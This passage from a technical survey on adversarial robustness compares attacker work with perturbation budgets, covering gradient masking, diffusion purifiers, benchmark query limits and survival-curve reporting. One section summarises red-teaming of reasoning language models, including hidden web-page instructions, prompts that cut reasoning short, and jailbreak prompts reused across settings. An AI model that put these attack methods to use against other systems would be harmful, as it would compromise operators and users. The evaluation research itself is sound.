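Gluch and colleagues also let the defender do extra work after seeing the input. They constructed a task with many valid answers to each question, on which an attacker can defeat any fixed model up to a certain size. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does about √S work on each batch of questions withstands attackers of size S, even though much smaller attackers can defeat those fixed models.

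## Measurements that vary one quantity and hold the other fixed

Nobody can measure A(ε, w) directly, because it refers to the best possible attacker, but an evaluator can run a particular attack with one limit fixed and vary the other. Dong and colleagues did this for 16 classifiers, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 15 attacks. They plotted accuracy against ε with the number of iterations or queries fixed, and accuracy against that number with ε fixed (at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10).

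They use the second set to separate worst-case accuracy, another name for exact robust accuracy, from what they call resistance. If an attack reduces one classifier's accuracy to zero in 10 iterations and another's in 100, the second classifier is more resistant. Resistance thus depends on the values of T(x, ε) across the test set and, like T, is defined for a particular attack.

### Different rankings at the same ε

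Results for four of the CIFAR-10 defences show how much depends on the attack. PGD-AT is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples from PGD. RSE (random self-ensemble) adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. ADP combines three networks whose training encourages them to differ in their predictions. Convex comes from a training method designed to make robustness provable, in this case at 2/255. These are their accuracies when ε is 8/255:

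| Attack | Access and limit | PGD-AT | RSE | ADP | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% | 86.1% | 94.1% | 66.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box, 1 step | 56.0% | 29.0% | 56.0% | 36.6% |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | White-box, 20 steps | 48.3% | 23.5% | 12.2% | 34.3% |
| NES | Black-box, 20,000 queries | 65.5% | 79.7% | 12.1% | 44.0% |
| NATTACK | Black-box, 20,000 queries | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.4% | 33.1% |

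NES estimates the gradient by comparing the classifier's scores at pairs of randomly chosen points near the image. It uses 100 pairs per step, so 20,000 queries allow about 100 steps. RSE is 14 points ahead of PGD-AT under NES but 25 points behind under BIM.

The two attacks differ in access and method as well as in the amount of work, so work alone does not explain the reversal. BIM uses the network's weights and needs only 20 steps, although against RSE each step takes several gradient evaluations to average over the random noise. NES has no access to the weights, and the noise makes its gradient estimates unreliable. NATTACK has the same access and query limit as NES, but instead of estimating a gradient it learns a probability distribution over nearby images, from which random samples are likely to fool the classifier. With only the method changed, RSE's accuracy is 31 points lower than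 under NES, at 48.6%, which is level with PGD-AT.

The first two attacks in the table make a cleaner comparison. Both are white-box, use the same ε and follow the sign of the gradient. The main difference is that one takes a single step of length ε and the other takes 20 shorter steps. ADP and PGD-AT are tied after one step, but ADP is 36 points behind after 20. The extra steps also reverse the ranking of ADP and Convex, with ADP going from 19 points ahead to 22 points behind.

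The smallest successful change also depends on the attack used to find it. For RSE, the median ℓ∞ change was 0.018 (about 5/255) with BIM and 0.293 (about 75/255) with NES. A curve of accuracy against ε would make the same network look fragile under BIM and highly robust under NES.

### From one gradient step to a thousand

In the figures mentioned earlier that Mądry and colleagues gave for their own CIFAR-10 network, later steps lowered accuracy less than earlier ones. The network lost 41.5 points of accuracy in twenty steps, of which 31.2 came from the first gradient evaluation, 6.1 from the next six and 4.2 from the next thirteen. This division is approximate because the figures come from separate runs with different step lengths. The step count alone does not determine the result, since Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% after 20 steps and Dong and colleagues measured 48.3% on PGD-AT.

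*ME-Net* (2019) reports longer runs for another network trained by the same method, which it compares with its own defence. ME-Net reconstructs each image by matrix estimation before classifying it, and is also trained on adversarial examples. The reconstruction has no useful gradient, so the attack uses an approximate one.

| Steps | Network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method | ME-Net, most complex version |
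|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| 7 | 47.2% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| 40 | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 45.1% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 52.8% |

On the first network, seven steps produce 94% of the errors that 1,000 steps produce. If the test set has 10,000 images, those seven steps break about 3,220 of them using at most 56,000 gradient evaluations, or 17 per success. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 breaks about ten more images. The extra 900 steps on each of the 4,510 surviving images take about 4 million gradient evaluations, or roughly 400,000 per success.

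The curve flattens early because most images that PGD can break take very little work. On the remaining images, the attack has usually reached a point where further steps hardly raise the loss. Restarting elsewhere in the ball may not help much. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and none ended with a much higher loss than the others. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

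ME-Net's curve flattens much later. Only about half of its eventual errors appear in the first seven steps, and its lead over the other network shrinks from 21 points at seven steps to 8 points at a thousand. ME-Net would be much harder to break for an attacker with a small limit on work, but only somewhat harder for one with a large limit. The curve may flatten late partly because the attack uses an approximate gradient, which could make each step less effective. If so, an attack with a better approximation would need fewer steps.

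A flat curve shows that one attack has stopped making progress, but another attack may still break more images. Croce and Hein compared attacks with the same number of iterations on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Average accuracy under their own version of PGD was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Under the best standard version of PGD, with cross-entropy, it was 54.8%. Changing the loss in their version lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 0.1 points from 900 additional steps on the network above.

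The remaining gap to AutoAttack varies by dataset. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, PGD with 1,000 steps and a fixed step size came within one percentage point of AutoAttack's published result on four of five ImageNet networks. The results were within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Papers can also disagree about which attack lowers accuracy more in the same number of steps. With cross-entropy, Croce and Hein's version of PGD beat the best of six standard versions on 32 of their 43 networks. But in *Stop Walking in Circles!*, which allowed each attack 500 iterations, the fixed-step attack left accuracy lower on five of seven networks, by up to 11 points. That difference is large enough to suggest that settings or implementation played a part. A reader who knows only ε and the iteration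 count could be wrong about the measured accuracy by ten points.

To draw a curve against work, the evaluator has to run Croce and Hein's attack separately for each iteration limit, because the attack's step sizes depend on that limit. The attack starts with large steps and first checks whether to reduce them after 22% of its iterations, which is step 22 with a limit of 100 and step 220 with a limit of 1,000. The longer run makes slower progress at first but ends with a higher loss, so its result after 100 steps underestimates what the attack could achieve with a limit of 100.

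The pattern also appears in classifiers of tabular data, such as rows of a spreadsheet. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) varied ε and the number of iterations separately. Changing ε affected accuracy drastically, while the number of gradient iterations had little effect on conventional neural networks. The number of iterations seemed to matter more for tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose models pretrained on many tables. Gradient attacks do not apply to classifiers built from decision trees, but the number of iterations of a gradient-free search did affect their accuracy.

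### Less work for the same result

Like the attack by Pan and colleagues, two methods from 2025 reduce the work while ε and the classifier stay the same. *Stop Walking in Circles!* detects the loops, described earlier, in which PGD can get stuck. Its attack stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops if one recurs. It also stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the input, which several popular software libraries don't do. The final accuracy is exactly the same as with the full 1,000 steps.

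On ten of the twelve networks tested, this removed between 42% and 96% of the iterations. The other two, both CIFAR-100 networks, rarely produced a loop within 1,000 steps, and the reduction was under 2%.

Nearly all the saving comes from images that the attack never breaks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the total fell from 5.97 million iterations to 216,000. The 2,392 images that the attack broke took about 7,600 iterations in both cases, or 3.2 each. The 5,961 survivors took 1,000 each without loop detection and an average of 35 with it. An attacker who needs only a success gains almost nothing, while an evaluator who has to test every image finishes about 28 times sooner if time is proportional to iterations. (The measured running time fell by 93%, or about 15 times.)

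The evaluator could spend the saved iterations on a more thorough search. A variant of the attack jumps to a new random starting point whenever it detects a loop, up to 500 iterations per image. On the same network, this variant used 14 times as many iterations on the surviving images and reduced accuracy from 59.61% to 59.34%. The largest such drop in accuracy across seven networks was 0.34 points, which also suggests that extending the same search adds little.

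Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, reduce the computation within each step instead. A neural network processes an image in layers, and once PGD has taken a few steps, each layer receives nearly the same input as in the previous step. In an undefended network with 18 layers, the values at one late layer changed by 47% at the first step they recorded but by only 12% three steps later. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, works as follows:

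1. It compares each layer's input with the input from the previous step.
2. If the relative change is below a chosen threshold, it reuses the layer's old output and skips the calculation.
3. Reusing an output would normally make the gradient through that layer zero, so the attack calculates a substitute gradient from the stored output.

A higher threshold saves more computation but makes the attack somewhat weaker. Hou and colleagues counted the computation for 20 ordinary steps as 100% and compared attacks that used less than this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. At every level of computation, Spiking-PGD reduced accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks did, and the difference was largest at the lowest levels. Their headline result, almost the same accuracy with less than 30% of the usual computation, is for training a robust network, not for attacking one. The computation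 figures for the attack count only its full calculations. The substitute gradients also take some work, so the attack may save less running time than these figures suggest.

Spiking-PGD is also an exception to the rule that a step takes the same computation at any ε. It saved more computation at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, because smaller changes to the image disturb the layers less and the attack can skip more calculations.

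Neither method changes A(ε, w), which already assumes the best attack, but a more efficient attack can lower the known upper bound on it.

### Query limits in recent benchmarks

Cinà and colleagues set AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes per image so that they could compare attacks fairly. An attack's score depends on the sizes of the changes it finds. For each image, the benchmark records the smallest successful change found by any attack in the collection. Together these give a best-known curve of accuracy against ε, and an attack's score, called its optimality, is

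(ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best-known curve),

where ρ₀ is accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero.

The four images from the earlier examples have smallest known changes of 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. In units of 1/255, ε₀ is 12 and the area under the best-known curve is the average distance, 7. An attack that finds changes of 3, 6, 9 and 12 has an area of 7.5, so its optimality is (12 − 7.5)/(12 − 7), or 90%. A smaller change that every attack in the collection missed would not affect the score.

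How an attack divides its passes can matter as much as the limit on their number. Two libraries implement Croce and Hein's version of PGD for ℓ1 changes, and on CIFAR-10 one implementation's optimality was about 91% and the other's about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting that started the weaker implementation from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could search for smaller changes.

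Scionis and colleagues build on this score in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They combine several minimum-norm attacks into a single test, available with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. To choose the combination, a program repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack gives the largest gain in optimality per query. They used 17 networks to choose the combinations and tested the results on 13 others. The table shows on how many of the 13 the largest version matched or beat AutoAttack:

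| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

AutoAttack is still slightly better at the task it was designed for, a single ℓ∞ budget, by an average of 0.2 points. The comparison does not hold work equal, because the combined test uses 12,000 queries on every image, while AutoAttack averaged at most 7,006 on these networks at the usual ε. But AutoAttack has to run again for each additional ε, so it can need far more queries for a whole curve.

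AutoAttack's query counts mostly reflect the images it never breaks. It uses 9,700 passes on each of these images, so a network that keeps 67.8% accuracy under attack must average at least 6,577 passes per image. The measured average for one such network was 6,687.

Tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 reduced measured accuracy on the 13 networks by at most 0.6 points at the usual ℓ∞ budget, but by as much as 3.2 points under ℓ1. Scionis and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers having worked more on ℓ∞ attacks, which are close to their limit even with few queries. If they are right, how steeply accuracy falls as queries increase depends partly on how well developed the attacks are, and a better ℓ1 attack could flatten the curve without any change to the networks.

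Both benchmarks use computation to get a tighter estimate of how far each image is from an error, but they do not rank networks by how much work an attacker has to do. Scionis and colleagues saved the smallest change found so far after every ten queries, and these records could support such a ranking. They show when each attack first came within a given ε, which is T(x, ε) for that attack to the nearest ten queries. Scionis and colleagues instead used the records to allocate queries among attacks. Their collection contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it would give a poor estimate for a network that masks its gradients.

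### Rankings when ε moves

Rankings at a fixed limit on work can also change as ε grows. In white-box tests by Dong and colleagues, a network trained with TRADES was more accurate than one trained with PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. The larger value is about 38/255, so many of the altered images may no longer be recognisable, and a lead at that budget has little practical meaning.

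Scionis and colleagues found more extensive changes in rank when they ranked networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Seventeen of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against ε. This removes the need to choose an ε but can hide the fact that a network is strong at small budgets and weak at large ones.

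The rankings by area hardly depended on the query limit. For six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. All three limits are well above the number of queries needed to break most of the breakable images, so this stability does not extend to an attacker limited to ten steps or to one without access to the weights.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because more queries cannot raise the new curve. The new network would do worse under the 12,000-query test, but it could still have the higher exact robust accuracy, since the established network's curve is also only an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it more.

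## Whether making attacks expensive counts as robustness

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the ε-ball contains none or the search missed them. Researchers have sometimes reported a failed search as if it showed that the ball contained none. This is the reverse of treating ε as a measure of work, and both mistakes confuse the perturbation budget with the attacker's work.

A common cause is gradient masking, which leaves an attack with no useful gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can spoil its gradients, and a way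 round each:

- *Shattered gradients.* The defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs this step as usual on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can often treat it as doing nothing.
- *Stochastic gradients.* The defence makes random changes, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
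- *Vanishing or exploding gradients.* The defence passes the image through a network again and again, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The attacker searches only among images that this loop would leave unchanged, and can then skip the loop when computing gradients.

These methods reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, within the limits on ε that each defence's paper had set. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues and one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

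The seven defences somewhat increased the work attacks required. Approximate gradients often require more iterations, and Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000. The human effort was also modest. Carlini and colleagues report that the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. The team published its code, so later attackers could skip most of that effort.

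Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the mistake a measure. They define a model's "obscurity to an adversary" as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that a particular attack measures. In terms of accuracy, this is measured robust accuracy minus exact robust accuracy. They re-tested five defences with stronger attacks, including one that estimates the gradient from the model's scores and so does not need the model's own gradients:

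| Dataset and ε | Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 75% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 47% | under 47% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Steps without useful derivatives | 15% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Random changes | 36% | under 1% |
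| ImageNet, 2/255 | A denoiser | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend's obscurity to the original attack was therefore at least 65 percentage points. Obscurity does not measure the attacker's work, so an image that would have taken 200 more gradient evaluations to break adds as much to it as one that would have taken 2¹⁰⁰.

### Diffusion purification

A later family of defences combines randomness with a long chain of computation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes DiffPure, which cleans images before classification using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from an image in many small steps. DiffPure adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's change, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise must be strong enough to mask all of the change, but if it is too strong, the model may be unable to restore the object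 in the picture.

Nie and colleagues reported accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget up to 5.44 points higher than the best adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet.

Computing a gradient through DiffPure takes a lot of memory, because the attacker normally has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model for which tracking five steps takes up to 25 GB of extra memory, and DiffPure runs dozens of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This keeps memory constant but does not save time, and the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small.

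Later work found that the early attacks had been too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) says that existing attacks failed on purifiers because of unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness, and presents an attack designed to overcome all three. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, many iterations and many random runs per iteration. The attack saved memory by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. The paper says this evaluation takes a lot of computation but is worthwhile "to avoid a false sense of security".

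In 2026, the difficulty of computing gradients still affected how researchers tested purifiers. *NADD* (2026) uses a purifier with 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and averages over 20 random runs, so each attack step has to compute gradients through 760 denoising steps. Where computing the full gradient was infeasible, the paper used an approximation from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which runs the purifier with fewer, longer steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives a method for computing exact gradients with less memory, and describes purifiers as particularly susceptible to attacks that use exact gradients.

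*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much measured accuracy can depend on when the attack stops. It tested purifiers on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent has to act on, using exact gradients averaged over the random noise. On 20 of the pages, it then continued the attack to 180 iterations and restarted it from scratch for 100 more. This lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points for another. The second drop is uncertain because there were so few pages (the paper's interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points). But if it is near 15 points, stopping early can change measured accuracy by more than the leads of 5 to 8 points that Nie and colleagues reported, although those came from different tasks.

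### The case for ignoring work

Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, whatever the reason for studying robustness. They recommend doubling the iterations and also plotting an attack's success rate against the number of iterations, at least for a few inputs, to check that the curve flattens. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the curve generally flattens within 1,000 iterations for white-box attacks, but they cite a case that took a million.

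At the prices assumed earlier for an image classifier, a million gradient evaluations cost about 13 cents. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand may still offer almost no protection, because the original attack cost so little.

RobustBench excludes the defences whose results are most likely to come from making attacks harder to carry out. These are models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that, without a proof of robustness, such defences often "only make gradient-based attacks harder". DiffPure's use of random noise alone makes it ineligible.

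These exclusions are mainly about measurement. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, and they promise to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test. Until then, they prefer a trustworthy leaderboard to one open to every defence, so a defence that required an enormous search from attackers would probably not appear on it.

Boreiko and colleagues faced the same question when they chose a filter to reject unnatural-looking prompts. Their filter scores a text by how often its word pairs occur in ordinary writing, which takes only a table look-up. They could have used the chatbot to score how natural the text was. This would have been about as fast for the defender, but the attacker would have had to run the chatbot on every candidate prompt. They decided against it because they feared "obfuscated security", in which attacks fail because they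 take too much computation and not because the model is robust. A filter that takes little computation lets other researchers keep attacking, which Boreiko and colleagues expect to lead to better models.

Yet the same paper lists the attacker's total computation among its layers of defence, because a high total makes some attacks impractical. The two positions are compatible if they serve different purposes, since a researcher looking for a model's weaknesses needs attacks to take little computation, while a company running the model would like them to take a lot.

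The company may also need attacks that take little work. Uesato and colleagues argue for "transparent" models, whose adversarial examples an efficient attack can find, partly because developers need to know before release whether a model can fail badly. Adversarial training also requires a supply of adversarial examples. If these take a lot of work to find, the developer has the same difficulty as the attacker and may release a model without knowing its faults.

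### The case for counting it

Cryptographers have to measure security by the work an attack requires because, as Garg and colleagues point out, every method that encrypts long messages with a short key is insecure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A measure that ignores the attacker's work, as exact robust accuracy does, would give AES the same score of zero as a cipher that is easy to break, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

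A limit on the work of running an attack is also compatible with Carlini and colleagues' assumption that the attacker spends "whatever time is necessary to develop the optimal attack". Cryptographers make much the same assumption when they give analysts years to look for a better method, but they still count the operations the best method takes to run. A(ε, w) likewise assumes the best possible attack and limits only the work of running it.

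Garg and colleagues suggest extending this approach to certificates. Existing certificates hold even against attackers with unlimited computation. A certificate that covered only efficient attackers might prove a higher accuracy, or a larger ε, for networks already in use. Nobody has one for an ordinary image classifier, and Garg and colleagues call it an open question whether practical tasks allow this kind of robustness. Such a certificate would depend on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve, as security proofs for ciphers do.

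Query limits need no such assumption, because the operator can enforce them. If a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day, an attack that takes 20,000 queries needs 20 days or 20 accounts. The operator cannot limit what attackers do on their own computers, so the protection disappears if the weights leak or if adversarial examples from another model also work on this one. A query limit is closer to NIST's cap of 2⁶⁴ decryptions than to a security level, since it restricts what the attacker may do without specifying how hard the attack is.

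### More thinking time for the defender

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) plotted attack success against the resources of both attacker and defender. They studied OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, language models that reason at length before answering, and varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks.

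In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Another task gave the model a web page with hidden instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most of these tests, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more resources, but with those resources fixed, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

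The attacker's axis does not always measure work, however:

| Attack | What Zaremba and colleagues varied | Which quantity it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour in the prompt | Length of the attacker's text | Perturbation set |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Number of insertions | Perturbation set |
| A language model that rewrites its attack after each failure | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Attacker work |
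| Gradient search over the numbers that represent the text | Number of optimisation steps | Attacker work |
| The same gradient search | Number of positions the attacker controls, and a cap on their size | Perturbation set |

An attacker who adds more examples to a prompt does hardly any more searching, because the examples repeat a pattern prepared in advance. The graph for that attack therefore shows how reasoning helps against a larger perturbation set. Only the rows for attempts and optimisation steps show that reasoning makes a successful input harder to find.

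In the gradient search, a large enough perturbation set can also cancel the benefit of more reasoning. When the numbers had no size limit, they grew to more than 1,000 times their normal size, and the success rate quickly approached 100% as the attacker controlled more positions. With a cap, more reasoning generally helped, although an attacker with enough positions still did well.

Zaremba and colleagues report other exceptions:

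- *Ambiguous policies.* When the attacker could rephrase a harmful request, the success rate did not fall with more reasoning. Many of the rephrased requests were arguably acceptable, so the model may have been right to answer them.
- *Too little reasoning.* One prompt got the model to think for less time than usual. It worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. The operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.
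- *Unproductive reasoning.* More reasoning helped on average, but at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. An attacker might be able to trap the model in a pointless line of thought.
- *Very little computation to start with.* In some tests success rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

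Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller models with public weights, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance after training on attacked data. This suggests that extra computation supplements other defences rather than replacing them.

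### New methods, reuse and the defender's own costs

Making a classifier take more work to attack helps a defender only for as long as attacks still require that work. A better method can suddenly remove the need for it, as happened to RSE when the black-box attack changed from NES to NATTACK with the same number of queries.

In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) took particular care over attacker work and still ran into this problem. Their defence breaks an image into patches, describes each patch with a few features, discards most of these at random and keeps only the signs of the rest. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a white-box attack using approximate gradients left it with 61.28% accuracy. Three adversarially trained networks kept 42% to 46% under attacks that used comparable computation.

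Bakiskan and colleagues then attacked a substitute network, which had the same first stage as their defence but a second stage trained to reconstruct the image, and used the resulting images against the defence. Its accuracy fell to 39.53%, below all three rivals. Both attacks used 20 steps and 40 random runs per step, but the new one also needed the substitute, which by their timings takes under three hours to train on one graphics card. The defence's earlier accuracy of 61.28% had therefore depended on attackers not thinking to use such a substitute.

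Estimates of attacker work fall in cryptography too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", so these systems were never as hard to break as people believed. The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much work an attack would take. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

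Estimates of strength for ciphers and classifiers differ mainly in how much they have been tested. According to the joint statement, systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Widely used ciphers have faced decades of such attempts, whereas six of the ICLR defences were almost completely broken within the year. If an estimate of attacker work needs this kind of testing to be credible, few classifiers have a credible estimate.

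An attack also stops requiring much work if others can reuse what one attacker has found. Finding one AES key does not help anyone decrypt a message encrypted under a different key. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries, which is true of a well-managed key. A masked gradient does not qualify, because once someone works out how to get round it, the method works on every image, and the defender has to retrain or redesign the model.

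Zaremba and colleagues measured reuse directly. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them at the other four:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts to find a new successful prompt | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
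| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Finding a working prompt took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. But an attacker who already had the other 80 prompts could expect one in five to work at that level, or about five tries per success instead of 22.6. Extra reasoning made existing prompts less reliable, though using them still avoided most of the work of finding a new one.

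The attacker's work also has to grow faster than the defender's, as it does with AES. Moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one adds four rounds of scrambling to the original ten, so encryption takes about 40% more work, while trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ times as much. The signature construction by Garg and colleagues has a similar advantage, since forging a signature is far harder than checking one.

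Diffusion purification has no such advantage. Suppose an attack takes 200 steps with 20 random runs per step, and a gradient evaluation takes as much compute as three forward passes. The attack then takes as much compute as 12,000 classifications, however many denoising steps the purifier has. Doubling the denoising steps doubles the compute for both the defender and the attacker. For a service that classifies a million ordinary images for every one that someone attacks, this would add over 80 times as much compute as it adds for the attacker.

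For reasoning models, the balance between attacker work and defender work is still unclear. The red-team results do not include how much more computation the highest reasoning level used, so the doubling in attempts cannot be compared with the defender's added work. The automated attacker stopped after 25 attempts, far fewer than a determined attacker could make with a program. The defender needs extra computation for every request that uses longer reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the highest levels for high-stakes cases, which would limit the added computation as long as the operator can identify those cases in advance.

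## How to write a robustness statement with both quantities

An operator who wants to know whether costly attacks would protect a particular service needs accuracy figures for attackers with particular resources. The evaluator can get them by recording the work to break, T(x, ε), for each input. The share of inputs still unbroken after work w is

S(ε, w) = share of inputs with T(x, ε) > w,

where an input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack has T = 0. This share is the upper bound on A(ε, w) described earlier.

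For a fixed ε, S falls or stays level as work w grows, forming what statisticians call a survival curve. In a medical trial, this curve shows the share of patients still alive after each number of years. Here, inputs replace patients and work replaces time. A full evaluation has one curve for each value of ε.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured attacks on AI agents this way in *Helpful to a Fault*. Their attacking program tried up to ten strategies for each harmful task, and they recorded the number of the first strategy that worked, or infinity if none did. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the method to conversations of up to eight rounds and counts the rounds until a model abandons a correct answer.

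The horizontal axis of a survival curve can measure perturbation budget instead of attacker work. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) plots curves for phishing detectors against the cost of altering the website. A change that takes less than a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. An exact search finds the lowest-cost successful alteration, but the curve does not include the work of that search. The cost limits which websites the attacker may submit, so the curve is the counterpart of accuracy against ε.

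### Inputs that survive the whole run

If an attack limited to 10,000 queries fails on an image, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 10,000. Survival analysts call this a censored observation, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. Unlike a patient's survival time, T can be infinite, because some images have no adversarial example within ε. The failed attack does not prove that the image is one of these, so the evaluator should count it separately from certified images.

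If every run has the same limit, the curve up to that limit is the share of images unbroken at each point. If runs stop at different points, for instance because a machine crashed, the standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) uses for programs that ran out of time while solving logical formulas. Whenever the attack breaks d of the n images still under attack, the estimator multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n. Suppose an attack breaks two of ten images at 10 gradient evaluations, one run crashes at 50, and the attack breaks a third image at 100. The estimate is 80% after the first two successes and 80% × 6/7, or 68.6%, after the third.

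This estimate is reliable only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how hard the image is to break. An evaluator who abandons images that seem too hard to break leaves the easier ones in the calculation, so the curve falls too fast and may drop below A(ε, w). Counting every abandoned image as unbroken avoids this problem and gives 70% in the example, a cruder estimate but still an upper bound.

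Censoring also limits which summary statistics the evaluator can report. The median work to break is the work at which the attack has broken half the inputs. If 60% of inputs survive all 10,000 queries, the evaluator can report the median only as "more than 10,000", but can still report the work at which the attack had broken 10% or 25% of inputs. In general, if a share s of inputs survives, the run determines every quantile up to 1 − s.

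Some papers take the median over only the inputs that the attack broke. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports medians of 2 or 3 steps calculated this way, but on the network that kept 67.5% accuracy, the median over all images was more than 1,000 steps. Allagan and colleagues also leave out unbroken inputs when they report the median effort needed to alter a phishing site. When they ruled out the slowest changes, such as making a new domain look long established, 17% to 19% of phishing sites could not get past some of the detectors, yet the reported median stayed the same.

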